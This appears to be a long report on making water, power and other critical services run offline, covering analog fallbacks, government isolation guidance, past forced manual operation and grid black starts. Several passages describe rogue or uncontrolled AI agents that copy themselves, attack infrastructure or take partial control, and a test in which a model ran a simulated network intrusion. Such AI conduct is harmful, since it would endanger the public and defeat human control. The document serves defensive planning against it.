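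Even a plain electrical wire may have software at the end of it. Lampe and colleagues describe a battery whose temperature sensor sends its reading to a management computer as a current along a wire. If the battery is too hot, the computer disconnects it with a 12-volt signal to a relay. Nobody on the network can intercept either signal, but the computer's software still determines when the battery is too hot, so a corrupted program could leave it connected. A thermal fuse melts at a fixed temperature, regardless of what the software does.

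The town could remove the controller. A float in the tank would close a switch when the water fell to three metres and open it at four. An outsider would have to visit the tank to interfere with it. However, the float cannot fill the tank ahead of a hot day or delay filling until electricity is cheaper at night, and it sends no alert if it sticks.

Under manual operation, a person reads a gauge and turns a switch. This suits a water pump because the tank gives the operator time. If twenty thousand people each use 150 litres a day, the town needs 3,000 cubic metres a day, so a tank holding 1,500 cubic metres lasts half a day and the operator can safely be ten minutes late. No person could react fast enough to protect the pump's motor from a short circuit, which has to be interrupted in a fraction of a second, so without software this requires a fuse or a mechanical trip. An outsider can also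 telephone a human operator with a false order, which is not possible with a float switch or a fuse.

The operator's costs rise roughly with the degree of isolation, though not evenly:

| Degree of isolation | Speed | Precision | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software separation | No loss | No loss | A little administration |
| Encrypted link | A delay too short to matter | No loss | Managing keys and devices |
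| One-way link out | Every change needs a call or a visit | No loss at the pump | Someone within reach of the site |
| Physical separation | No loss while linked | No loss | Building and maintaining a second network |
| Isolated digital control | Every change needs a visit | Good locally, but blind to the rest of the system | Site staff, hand-carried updates |
| Analog control | Immediate, but only for the task it was built for | Keeps within a fixed band | Inspection, adjustment, finding spare parts |
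| Manual operation | Minutes | Depends on the operator | Someone on duty at all hours |

Labour is the largest cost at the bottom of the table. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If the town had six remote pumping stations, it would need about 25 people to staff them, compared with four or five for a single control room. Two people on each shift could instead drive from tank to tank, which would take eight or nine people in total.

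SBA Research notes that suppliers have also stopped offering some analog products and spare parts. It argues that keeping old mechanisms will never again be as cheap as it is now, because rebuilding them later would cost much more and might be impossible.

### Analog control as policy

Several security specialists argued for analog fallbacks before any government adopted them. SBA Research names Dan Geer, Andy Bochman, Ralph Langner and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who wrote in 2014 about US dependence on computer systems.

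The US Senate became interested after December 2015, when a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut off more than 225,000 people. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources report on the bill of that name, notes that the attack could have been worse and that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did. Senators introduced versions of the bill in 2016, 2017 and 2019, and it became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act.

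The programme was small. The bill authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot at the national laboratories and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. The Department of Energy told the committee in 2017 that it had invested more than $210 million in energy cybersecurity projects since 2010, about eighteen times what the bill authorised. According to Utility Dive, the pilot was to research and test solutions that included "analog and nondigital control systems". Companies could choose whether to take part, and the bill gave no agency new powers to regulate them.

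Security Today (2019) reported that some experts welcomed a return to manual operation as a legitimate way to secure the grid, while others expected it to be costly and inefficient. Ian Thornton-Trump, head of security at AMTrust Europe, saw no need to disconnect equipment from the internet, only to prevent anyone from controlling it that way. A one-way link would meet much of his objection, because it would carry readings to the utility but no commands back to the equipment.

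The analog part of the plan had few visible results. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the main results of the law: a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, a reference design for control networks in the electricity industry, and 20 categories of vulnerability. These may well be useful, but none is a tested analog control that a utility could install. The same page describes the department's final report on the programme as "coming soon".

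The June 2025 paper *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* renews the case for analog fallback, this time as protection against AI. A MAICA is an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state without human direction. The paper compares it with a robot weapon that has escaped control. The robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but the software can keep copying itself, so infrastructure would have to keep working while the agent was still active.

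Besides local human control, the paper recommends dividing networks so that an agent in a water-treatment controller cannot move on to the power supply. It also proposes "analogue redundancies": non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling systems, and recovery procedures that do not rely on compromised networks. It acknowledges that much of this advice is old. The paper does not estimate the cost of the measures or rank them, so a utility with forty pumps would still have to decide which ones should get a float switch.

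### Defences that rest on physical limits

The paper also suggests, in answer to a different objection, why analog equipment might be particularly hard for an AI system to interfere with. Data on a network comes in well-specified, labeled formats, which makes a networked pump easy for an agent to understand. To interfere with a float switch behind a fence, however, the agent would need a robot or a human helper.

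In 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater developed a general method from this sort of limit. As Gruetzemacher describes it, defenders build their security on physical and informational limits that even a superintelligent system cannot get around. They aim to leave the system only with methods of attack that have a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people to help. At the waterworks, an AI system that could once have stopped the pump with a single command would have to talk an operator into stopping it, and the operator might report the call.

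Some of these limits are firmer than others. A spring will trip at the same speed however intelligent the attacker is, as long as somebody maintains it. Most encryption relies on the assumption that nobody will find a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses they found had always existed, so people had been relying on a limit that did not exist. Of the two safeguards mentioned earlier, physical shutdown controls for power stations now look safer than cryptographic authorisation for robots.

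## Can working plants be cut off and kept running?

CI Fortify, the guidance on isolating critical plants, is the closest that governments have come to asking for an industrial reserve. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, asked operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to disconnect vital operational technology (OT) from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to be able to rebuild that OT completely. Critical services are those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and the economy. A town's waterworks, for example, would have to keep supplying water but could suspend billing.

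Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the agency, explained the three-month figure in an interview for iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. It is meant to make managers plan, not to estimate how long an attack would last. A utility might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt the business, so managers have to work out another way to operate. If three months then turned into six, they would have had time to extend the plan.

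On 5 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a version modelled on the Australian one. CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a conflict, they should assume that telecommunications, internet and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to the operational technology (OT) network.

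Attackers who are already inside the network may also have tampered with ordinary backups. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore tells operators to keep tested copies of firmware and settings offline, and to store spare equipment where they can reach it quickly. This advice is probably the most important part of CI Fortify after a partial AI takeover.

Neither version is compulsory. ASD is not a regulator and cannot enforce its advice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) tells clients that the US guidance is not binding, but that a company will find it hard to ignore after an incident, when insurers, courts and regulators may ask whether it had prepared.

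The three-month target also applies only to network links, not to deliveries. Suppose the town's waterworks treats 3,000 cubic metres of water a day with 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre. It uses 6 kilograms a day, or 540 kilograms in 90 days. A waterworks with 60 kilograms in stock could meet the isolation target as long as a lorry brought more every ten days. If a national emergency stopped deliveries, it would run out of chlorine after ten days, even though its pumps still worked.

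### What the agencies expect of AI

The agencies wrote CI Fortify with states and criminals in mind. The Australian Signals Directorate names Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has targeted infrastructure in the United States and the Asia-Pacific since 2021, and warns of ransomware gangs. The American version is about war, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that intelligence agencies fear China might sabotage Western infrastructure to keep the United States and its allies out of a conflict over Taiwan.

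The guidance discusses AI as a tool for attackers. ASD's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists "advanced AI" among the things making attackers more capable and more willing to act. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) made a stronger statement in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence within months, and told company leaders to ask whether each system needs to be exposed at all and to isolate those that don't.

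CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) reported numerous incidents in which attackers had used AI agents to automate parts of a break-in, including at critical infrastructure organisations. The agents exploit the same weaknesses with the same methods as human attackers, but they work faster and against more targets.

Officials have dealt separately with AI agents that cause incidents during development. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that US agencies published in October for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Those practices are meant for developers, and CI Fortify, which is meant for waterworks, does not cover attacks by an AI system that nobody controls.

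Much of the work is the same whether the threat is a rogue AI or a foreign army, because unplugging a cable stops commands from either. The two threats call for different measures mainly in cyber defence. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies urge operators to use AI tools to find vulnerabilities and monitor for unusual behaviour. This is sensible advice against criminals, but a plant that relies on an AI monitoring service would lose it on disconnecting, and if people lost control of AI, a rogue system might get in through that service.

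There is a little evidence on whether separate networks slow an AI attacker. In April, ASD (2026) summarised the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On some runs the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without help. When the testers divided the network, particularly between office systems and OT, the model often got stuck and needed a person to prompt it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might have been harder to attack. But developers have released stronger models since the spring, and the result is weak evidence about those.

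### How a plant prepares to disconnect

In July 2026 the Australian and American agencies published a guide with the FBI and other partners. It sets out six steps that both the town's waterworks and a large utility could follow.

Staff first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. For the waterworks, these are probably the pumps, the tank sensors and the chlorine dosing. Hutchison told iTnews that operators may find this difficult, because an essential system may sit on the office network, and managers may consider a system vital when the water would flow without it.

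Next, they identify the customers who most need the service and set a target for how much to supply. The town normally uses 150 litres per person a day. If 50 litres would be enough in an emergency, the target is 1,000 cubic metres a day, a third of normal output, and the waterworks can plan for fewer pumps and less chlorine. Delivering the water to the right people is harder. In the briefing covered by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that an electricity company can choose to supply one customer instead of another, but water systems aren't designed to do that. The waterworks can't send water only to the clinic, so it would have to persuade everyone to use less.

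In the third step, staff group equipment by how critical and how exposed to attack it is. They then map every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, mobile and satellite links, and other utilities. For each connection, they record who owns it, what information it carries and how long the plant can do without it.

The fifth step, building the physical separation, is the expensive one, and a plant has to do it before it can isolate. If the pump controls and the payroll share a switch, staff can't cut off one without disturbing the other. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants backup generators and batteries out of reach of the office network, because an attacker who can turn off a generator can stop a pump that depends on it without reaching the pump's controls.

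Finally, the operator writes a plan, keeps a paper copy and tests it. The agency recommends disconnecting all the vital systems in the same test, because testing them one at a time can miss ways they depend on each other. While the plant is isolated, staff have to keep checking that nobody has reconnected it by accident.

### Dependencies that show up late

A plant that looks separate can still rely on shared computers. Besides time signals and login services, the Australian Signals Directorate lists shared storage, the servers that translate machine names into addresses, and the document system that holds copies of firmware. The control software may also run on the same physical computer as office programs. Crowell & Moring add licensing servers, which some recovery procedures depend on. A technician with the right backup and a new controller could still be unable to start the software because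 it can't confirm its licence with the manufacturer.

Some of these dependencies would stop the plant within minutes. Others could take weeks, so a short test won't find them. Suppose the waterworks has ten digital certificates, the electronic credentials that let devices trust each other. Each lasts a year, they expire at unrelated times, and staff can renew them only through a server at head office. The chance that at least one expires during an isolation of d days is

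1 − (1 − d/365)^10.

The chance that a certificate expires is about 3% during a one-day test and about 94% during 90 days of isolation. A waterworks could therefore pass a one-day test every year and still be very likely to have a certificate expire during a real three-month isolation. Staff could check the expiry dates on paper, but only if they knew about the certificates.

iTnews gives a recent example of how far a shared service can reach. On 8 July 2026 a nationwide outage at the Australian telecommunications company Telstra interrupted calls for millions of people, including calls to the emergency services, along with card payments and regional trains in Victoria.

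### A transmission company in five stages

The joint guide describes a fictitious electricity transmission company, which owns high-voltage lines and the substations that connect them. The company disconnects in five stages, each of which makes an attack harder but also makes its work more laborious.

In the first stage, the company blocks remote workers from the OT. An engineer who would normally fix a fault from home has to drive in. In the second, it blocks remote access from its own offices, and staff have to go to the control room. In the third, it cuts all connections between the OT and other systems. Readings no longer reach the billing and planning departments automatically, so people presumably have to write them down and carry or phone them across.

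The fourth stage cuts lower-priority links to the OT of neighbouring companies, and the fifth cuts the rest. By then the company would probably have lost its data link to the independent system operator, which coordinates power stations and lines across a region. A controller could still see the company's own substations, but would need a telephone or radio to find out what was happening beyond them. The Australian Signals Directorate tells companies to work through these problems with their neighbours in advance.

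The company should also decide beforehand what would trigger each stage. Hutchison told iTnews that full isolation would probably be the last measure, after a gradual reduction in exposure. This works if the danger builds up over days or weeks, as it might before a war. If AI agents can get through a network in an hour, the company may have to go straight from normal operation to the fifth stage. It would also have to do so if a government shut down the networks without notice to avoid warning an AI system. A company that has only practised one stage at a time would be going directly to the fifth stage for the first time during an emergency.

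Neighbouring companies may also all disconnect at once. A plan that would work for one company disconnecting alone may then fail if it depends on someone at the next company having time to answer the phone.

### Sites that can't fully isolate

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) acknowledges that complete physical isolation "may not be operationally feasible" at each site for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or have sites spread over a wide area. ASD (2026) therefore gives different advice for different types of infrastructure. An industrial plant on one site should separate and isolate its vital operational technology. A distributed operator should use its own cables where possible and encrypted links elsewhere. An online service has to stay connected, so it can only strengthen its defences.

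Most of what the town needs in the first days comes from systems spread over many sites. Water networks have remote pumping stations, power companies have substations, and telephone companies have exchanges and masts. These operators can either keep some network links, and accept the doubts about encryption, or send people to the sites. Card payments are an online service, so the town should plan to do without them.

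CISA (2026) still calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution, but few plants seem to be close to it. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found OT and medical devices sharing parts of a network with other equipment. This suggests that many plants would have to separate their equipment before they could disconnect it. It doesn't show how many would fail if they disconnected, since a connected plant can still have a good plan for doing so.

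Progress will probably be slow. Hutchison said operators would have to invest and perhaps redesign their systems, and that ASD had timed the guide to influence multi-year budgets. In the United States, CISA had begun only a couple of pilot assessments by May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the regional offices that do much of this work had lost staff to layoffs, retirements and forced moves, although the agency had permission to hire 329 people.

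### Organisations that had to work by hand

No operator appears to have published results from a three-month isolation test. The best evidence comes from organisations that attackers forced offline without warning, and their output ranged from nearly full to none.

Ukraine's electricity companies did best. In the December 2015 attack that drew the US Senate's attention to analog controls, intruders took control of operators' computers at three regional distribution companies and cut the power by opening circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report faults, and corrupted the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the control rooms couldn't close the breakers again. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres were still not fully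 working two months later, so staff had to keep operating some equipment on site.

The attackers had damaged the controls but not the transformers or lines, and the companies still had staff who could switch a substation by hand. The response did not follow a rehearsed plan. iTnews contrasts Ukraine's improvisation with the planned isolation that ASD recommends, and notes that Ukrainian engineers isolated substations manually again during the 2016 attack.

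Colonial Pipeline, by contrast, had working machinery but shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution after the 2021 attack on its office systems, although it ran one section manually for a time. The Australian Signals Directorate records a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast that followed. The US pipeline regulator later proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, largely because the company hadn't planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

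The aluminium company Norsk Hydro is the most useful case for planning a reserve, because a single attack affected parts of the company very differently. In March 2019 ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, hit about 22,000 of its computers across 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay. Its smelters, which make the metal, switched to more manual work and stayed close to normal output. The division that presses aluminium into shaped lengths fell to about half its output in the first days. After a week most of that division was back to 70% or 80%, but the unit that makes building products such as window and façade systems was still almost at a standstill.

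The likely reason is that some jobs need more information than others. A smelter makes large quantities of much the same thing, and the crew can see what the furnace or cell needs next. A press crew needs to know which of many shapes a customer ordered. A façade is made of different parts for one particular building, so nobody knows what to cut without the order files. Hydro later estimated the total cost at 650 to 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $75 million to $90 million.

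Hospitals also depend heavily on information. On 14 May 2021 Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, switched off all its computer systems after a ransomware attack. Doctors and nurses went back to paper, and staff carried or phoned laboratory results to the wards. Emergency departments stayed open, but hospitals interrupted radiotherapy and cancelled many outpatient appointments, which fell by up to 80% in some areas. Systems came back gradually over four months. The HSE put the cost at about €80 million by late 2022.

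Doctors could treat a broken arm without a computer, but they could not safely give radiotherapy without the treatment plan. The town's clinic already uses paper charts and does simpler work, so it would lose less, but it could not get its patients' hospital records, which are kept in another city.

Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, stopped making cars for about five weeks, and returned to normal output only in mid-November. A modern car factory keeps few parts in stock and needs thousands delivered to the line in the right order for each car. Even if every robot had worked, nobody could have managed those deliveries on paper at the usual speed. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000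 organisations.

| Case | Systems lost | Work done by hand | Output or service | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Remote control of substations, many computers | Closing breakers on site | Power back for all customers within hours | About 6 hours without power; limited control for over two months | No official estimate known |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | About 22,000 computers | Smelting, some pressing, orders on paper | Smelters near normal; pressing about 50%, then 70–80%; building products near zero | Worst in the first weeks | 650–800 million kroner |
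| Irish health service, 2021 | All central systems, including patient records | Notes, prescriptions, laboratory results | Emergency care open; outpatient visits down by up to 80% in some areas | About four months, improving throughout | About €80 million by late 2022 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Systems for production, parts and sales | Almost no production | Zero, then a gradual restart | About five weeks stopped; normal after about eleven | £1.9 billion to the UK economy |

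The costs are not comparable, because JLR's figure includes its suppliers and dealers while the others mostly cover the victim's own losses. The shares of output are a better guide, and they suggest that a reserve should consist of plants that make large amounts of a few simple things. They also suggest that a factory with many products should choose two or three in advance and print the drawings. "By hand" also means something different in each row. At the Ukrainian substations, people operated the equipment directly. At Hydro and in Irish hospitals, much of the manual work was paperwork, and many machines still ran under their own digital controls. Only the Ukrainian case comes close to showing what happens when the controls are gone, and it involved one simple action at each breaker.

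### What the victims could still rely on

All these organisations had help from outside, where most things still worked. Ukraine's crews had fuel for their vans, and the rest of the national grid was live, so closing a breaker was enough to restore power. Hydro could bring in experts from Microsoft and buy new computers. The HSE sent some cancer patients to private hospitals. JLR borrowed from banks, and the British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help it pay its suppliers. The town would have none of this outside help if the networks were off everywhere.

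A plant cut off from networks still depends on outside supplies. When JLR stopped, thousands of other companies lost business. If its suppliers had stopped too, JLR could not have restarted in October, even with its own computers repaired. Hydro's smelters likewise needed a steady supply of electricity. A smelter that loses power for more than a few hours can be ruined because the metal solidifies in the cells, and skilled manual work cannot prevent that.

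The attackers also held back, or at least had limited aims. The criminals who attacked the HSE gave it the decryption key for free after six days, which made recovery much faster. A PwC review for the HSE concluded that the harm could have been far worse if they had targeted medical devices or destroyed data on a large scale. A rogue AI that wanted to prevent recovery would have no reason to hand over a key, and it could also attack the manual work, as the attackers in the Ukrainian case began to do by jamming the call centre.

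A more informative test would disconnect several organisations in one district at the same time. The waterworks, the power company, the clinic and a fuel depot could run for two weeks without outside data links or deliveries, while safety staff stood by to reconnect them. The test would be inconvenient and fairly expensive, and some services would probably fail within days, but the operators would learn which ones while they could still call suppliers for help.

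## How would electricity be generated and restarted?

In a test like that, the power company would probably determine how long the others lasted, because they all need electricity. Batteries and small generators can cover a gap of hours or days, but then the generators need refueling, and the pumps at the fuel depot need power too. At least one power station therefore has to be able to start without outside help.

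A black start means restarting a power system from a total shutdown without outside electricity. It is harder than restoring power was for the Ukrainian crews in 2015, because their national grid was still live.

### A minimum supply

A town of 100,000 people that limits itself to an average of 50 watts per person needs 5 megawatts, or 120 megawatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so the town would burn 30,000 litres a day, roughly one road tanker. Over the 90 days that CI Fortify asks for, it would burn 2.7 million litres, enough to fill a tank 20 metres across and almost 9 metres high. The town of 20,000 in the earlier examples would need a fifth of that.

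Fifty watts per person is less than a tenth of what mainland Spain was using on the morning after its blackout in April 2025. Demand then was about 25,800 megawatts, or roughly 570 watts for each of its 45 million or so inhabitants, including industry. The American average is around 1,400 watts. At the Spanish rate, the town would need 57 megawatts and 340,000 litres of diesel a day, and its 90-day stock would last eight days.

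Pumping water would use only about 6% of the minimum supply. Raising a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes 0.27 kilowatt-hours in theory and about 0.45 with an ordinary pump, so pumping the usual 150 litres per person would use about 7 megawatt-hours a day. The rest of the supply could run the sewage works, the clinic, cold stores, a flour mill, workshops and radios.

Each person's share of the electricity, about 50 watts, would be too little for cooking or heating at home. A 2-kilowatt kettle uses the share of 40 people. The town would have to disconnect most streets, or give each district power for a few hours a day. Appeals to save electricity wouldn't be enough, because a few thousand kettles running at once would overload the station.

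Demand also varies, so the station needs more capacity than average demand requires. If it had six 1.5-megawatt diesel generators, four could meet a peak of 6 megawatts while staff serviced the other two.

### What a generator needs besides fuel

A generator needs some energy to start. A small diesel engine gets this from a battery or a bottle of compressed air. A hydroelectric unit needs a little power to open its water gates and magnetise its rotor, which a battery can supply. A large coal station has to run pumps, fans and fuel mills before it can produce anything. A 400-megawatt station might need 20 megawatts for this, four times the town's minimum.

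Once it is running, the generator has to keep a steady frequency, which is 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe. When somebody switches on a pump, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning rotor, which slows down. A governor then lets in more fuel or water to bring the speed back. Until it does, the frequency falls at a rate of

ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

hertz per second. Here ΔP is the added load, f is the normal frequency, S is the generator's rating, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning parts could supply that rating.

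If staff connect half a megawatt of load at once to a 5-megawatt hydroelectric unit with an H of 3 seconds, the frequency starts falling by 0.83 hertz per second, whereas the same load would have no noticeable effect on a national grid. If they connect 2 megawatts to the unit, the frequency starts falling by 3.3 hertz per second and would reach 48 hertz, the last threshold for Spain's automatic disconnection of customers, in about 0.6 seconds. The water gates could not open far enough in that time, so operators of a small grid add load in small steps.

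The size of each step is also hard to judge. A street that normally draws 200 kilowatts may draw several times as much after a long outage, because all its refrigerators and heaters start together.

The generator must also hold the right voltage by adjusting the current that magnetises its rotor. Large motors pull the voltage down when they start, while long lines with few customers push it up. The station also needs fuses or relays that disconnect a damaged line. A small generator delivers much less current into a short circuit than the national grid does, so relays set for normal conditions may not react. Engineers have to work out the settings for the small grid in advance.

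### From one machine to a small grid

Suppose the town has a hydroelectric unit and some diesel generators. The table lists the steps of a black start, the technology operators usually rely on for each step, and what they could use instead.

| Step | What staff do | Usual software or telecoms | Manual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the network | Open the breakers and check that every line is dead | Remote control and screen readings | Crews with paper diagrams and voltage testers |
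| Start one unit | Bring it up to speed and set the voltage | Digital governor and voltage regulator | Mechanical governor, voltage set by hand |
| Supply the station itself | Start cooling pumps and battery chargers | Station control computer | Switches on site |
| Energise one line | Connect a line and its transformer, then check the voltage | Digital protection relays | Fuses and electromechanical relays |
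| Add load | Connect a water pump, wait for the frequency to settle, then connect the next load | Live data, and telecoms between control room and substations | Frequency meter and two-way radio |
| Add another generator | Match its speed, voltage and phase to the grid, then close the breaker | Automatic synchroniser | Synchronising lamps or a dial, and a practised operator |
| Join a neighbouring grid | Match the two grids and agree who controls the frequency | Data links and computer models | Radio and a written plan |

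An island is a small grid that runs on its own. To start a larger power station, operators build a cranking path, which the security company Sophos describes as a part of the network they can isolate to carry power from one generator to the next.

Matching the phase takes skill. If an operator closes the breaker when the two machines are badly out of step, the jolt can break a shaft. When two stations supply the same island, their operators also need to agree which station corrects the frequency and which shares the load. If both stations are set to hold the frequency exactly, they can work against each other.

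With a few breakers and one power station, a crew could manage all of this by radio. A national grid has thousands of substations, so its operators rely much more on remote control.

### The Iberian restart of April 2025

Spain and Portugal had to restart almost their entire grids after the blackout of 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report by a panel of European experts. A voltage surge caused the blackout by making one power plant after another disconnect. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, published that June, found no sign of a cyberattack. Restarting the grids was easier than it would be after an AI takeover, because nobody was interfering and the rest of Europe still had power.

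Portugal had two plants that could black start, meaning start without power from the grid. Its grid operator asked them to do so at 12:35 and 12:43, within ten minutes of the collapse, according to the trade magazine PAC World. The first attempts failed. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reports that the plants finally started at 16:11 and 17:26, so Portugal had no section of grid running on its own power for more than three and a half hours. At 18:36 a line from Spain became live and sped up the rest of the restoration.

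Spain had planned to restart its grid from hydroelectric plants in seven zones, with help from its neighbours. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, describes a restoration that instead began with power from France and Morocco, with black-start plants supplementing it. A line from France was live 11 minutes after the collapse.

Spain relied heavily on imported power early in the restart, according to the Spanish government's hourly figures. At 16:30 it was supplying 1,905 megawatts, or 8% of expected demand, and 1,375 of those came from France. The other 530, some of which came from Morocco, would have covered about 2%. Supply reached about half of demand by 22:30 and almost all of it by 07:00 the next day. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely on its own black-start plants, many of which performed badly.

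According to the Spanish government, several plants that were legally required to black start could not do so stably, and joined the grid only after power arrived from another electrical island. Power Magazine lists failed attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. But the government's report includes islands that hydroelectric plants started in Galicia and in Asturias and Cantabria. Perhaps some plants there worked while others failed, or an island ran for a while and then collapsed. The government has proposed penalties for plants that don't meet their black-start duty.

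A working black-start plant may not supply the nearest town at first, because its power may go to nuclear stations instead. These need outside power for cooling and other systems, or else they depend on their own emergency generators. Spain's operators secured outside power for the country's nuclear stations early, and every station had confirmed its supply by 14:46.

Communication failures caused further delay. Some distribution companies could not remotely control their substations even after the substations had power again, so crews had to drive out. Power Magazine adds that voice links failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the national grid operators' own systems kept working. Solar panels that nobody could control also made some islands unstable, because their output changed the balance operators were trying to hold.

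In the Balearic Islands, by contrast, no customers lost power. The islands were importing 96.5 megawatts from the mainland when the undersea link failed, and their frequency fell to about 49 hertz, but generators already running there replaced the lost imports. The islands then ran on their own for about 26 hours. A town with its own power station could aim for the same result by keeping some units running every day and setting them to separate from the grid when it fails. It would then need a black start only if the separation failed.

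The expert panel recommended realistic tests of black start and island operation every three years. According to Digital Substation, operators should also test after major changes to voltage regulators or protection. The panel also wanted grid operators and important power stations to have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not use public networks. Twenty-four hours would have covered most of the Iberian restart, but is far less than the three months in CI Fortify.

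### Restarting during a cyberattack

The US military research agency DARPA has tested the harder case of restarting a grid while attackers are still active. Its programme, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), began in 2016 and aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. DARPA held seven exercises, most of them on Plum Island, New York, where it could separate part of the grid from the mainland.

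For an exercise in November 2018, DARPA built 18 substations, two mock utilities and two sources of generation. Grid operators had to restart the grid from a generator, extend power from one substation to the next and synchronise the two utilities while a team of hackers attacked. Newman (2018) reports that one attack tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations and the operators had to begin again.

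Attackers can also hide what they have done. Walter Weiss, who ran the RADICS programme, gives the example of a screen that shows a dead substation as live, so nobody thinks of sending power there. Some of the RADICS tools therefore measured the state of the grid independently, and others set up a separate emergency network for the responders. In a small town, an employee with a voltmeter and a radio could do much the same.

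DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the last exercise, a five-day test with three utilities in October 2020. Volunteers from power companies and the National Guard ran the tools, which researchers had run in earlier exercises, and the tools detected threats on the test grid. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the agency that paid for the work and gives no restoration times, so it is not evidence that a real utility could meet the seven-day goal. The hackers in the exercise were also people, and AI agents can now attack much faster.

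One of the sensors could be useful in a reserve because it lets staff check a controller without connecting anything to it. It picks up the faint radio signals the controller gives off and compares them with those it gives off when running its normal software. The sensor relies on machine learning, however, so the town would need a trusted copy from before the crisis.

DARPA also says that when a utility loses its control software, engineers need weeks to rebuild models of tens of thousands of points on the grid from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. An island with a dozen substations is small enough for engineers to do the calculations beforehand and keep them on paper. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the US Department of Energy has since turned the exercise into training for utilities.

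### Diesel, water, sun and wood

Diesel generators are the easiest source to install, and they start within minutes. However, untreated diesel keeps for only about a year before water, microbes and sediment begin to cause trouble. Clean tanks, additives and regular testing can extend this to several years. A year's supply for the town would be 11 million litres, and in normal times the town could hardly use that much before it degraded. Older engines with mechanical fuel injection need no software, but most new ones will not run without their electronic control unit.

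Hydroelectricity is better wherever there is a suitable river. The output in kilowatts is

9.81 × Q × h × η,

where Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, h is the height of the fall in metres and η is the efficiency. With a fall of 50 metres and an efficiency of 85%, the town would need 12 cubic metres per second for its 5 megawatts. The machines can last for decades, and a mechanical governor can control them. But the manufacturer usually makes the turbine for one site, so a replacement may be hard to find, and a dry summer can halve the output.

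Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying a whole town with them takes a lot of equipment. In a sunny place, a kilowatt of panels yields about 4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the town would need 30 megawatts of panels and enough batteries for the night. In a northern European winter, the yield can fall below 1 kilowatt-hour a day, and the town would need more than 120 megawatts. The inverters that turn the panels' direct current into grid power run on software, and most shut down when there is no grid to follow. Panels wired straight to a direct-current pump need no inverter, and the pump can fill a tank while the sun shines, so no battery is needed either.

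Wood gas comes from heating wood with too little air to burn it completely. The mixture, mainly nitrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrogen, can run an ordinary petrol engine, or a diesel engine with a little diesel added for ignition. Many Europeans ran vehicles on it during the Second World War. It suits a mill or a workshop better than a town. At about 1.2 kilograms of dry wood per kilowatt-hour, the town would burn 144 tonnes a day, and a forest that grows 5 tonnes per hectare a year would have to cover about 105 square kilometres to supply it. Tar also clogs the engines, and a carbon monoxide leak can kill the operators.

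| Source | Supply for 5 megawatts | Storage life | Spare parts | Need for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 30,000 litres a day | About a year, longer with care | Filters, injectors, fuel pumps, lubricating oil | None in older engines, essential in most new ones |
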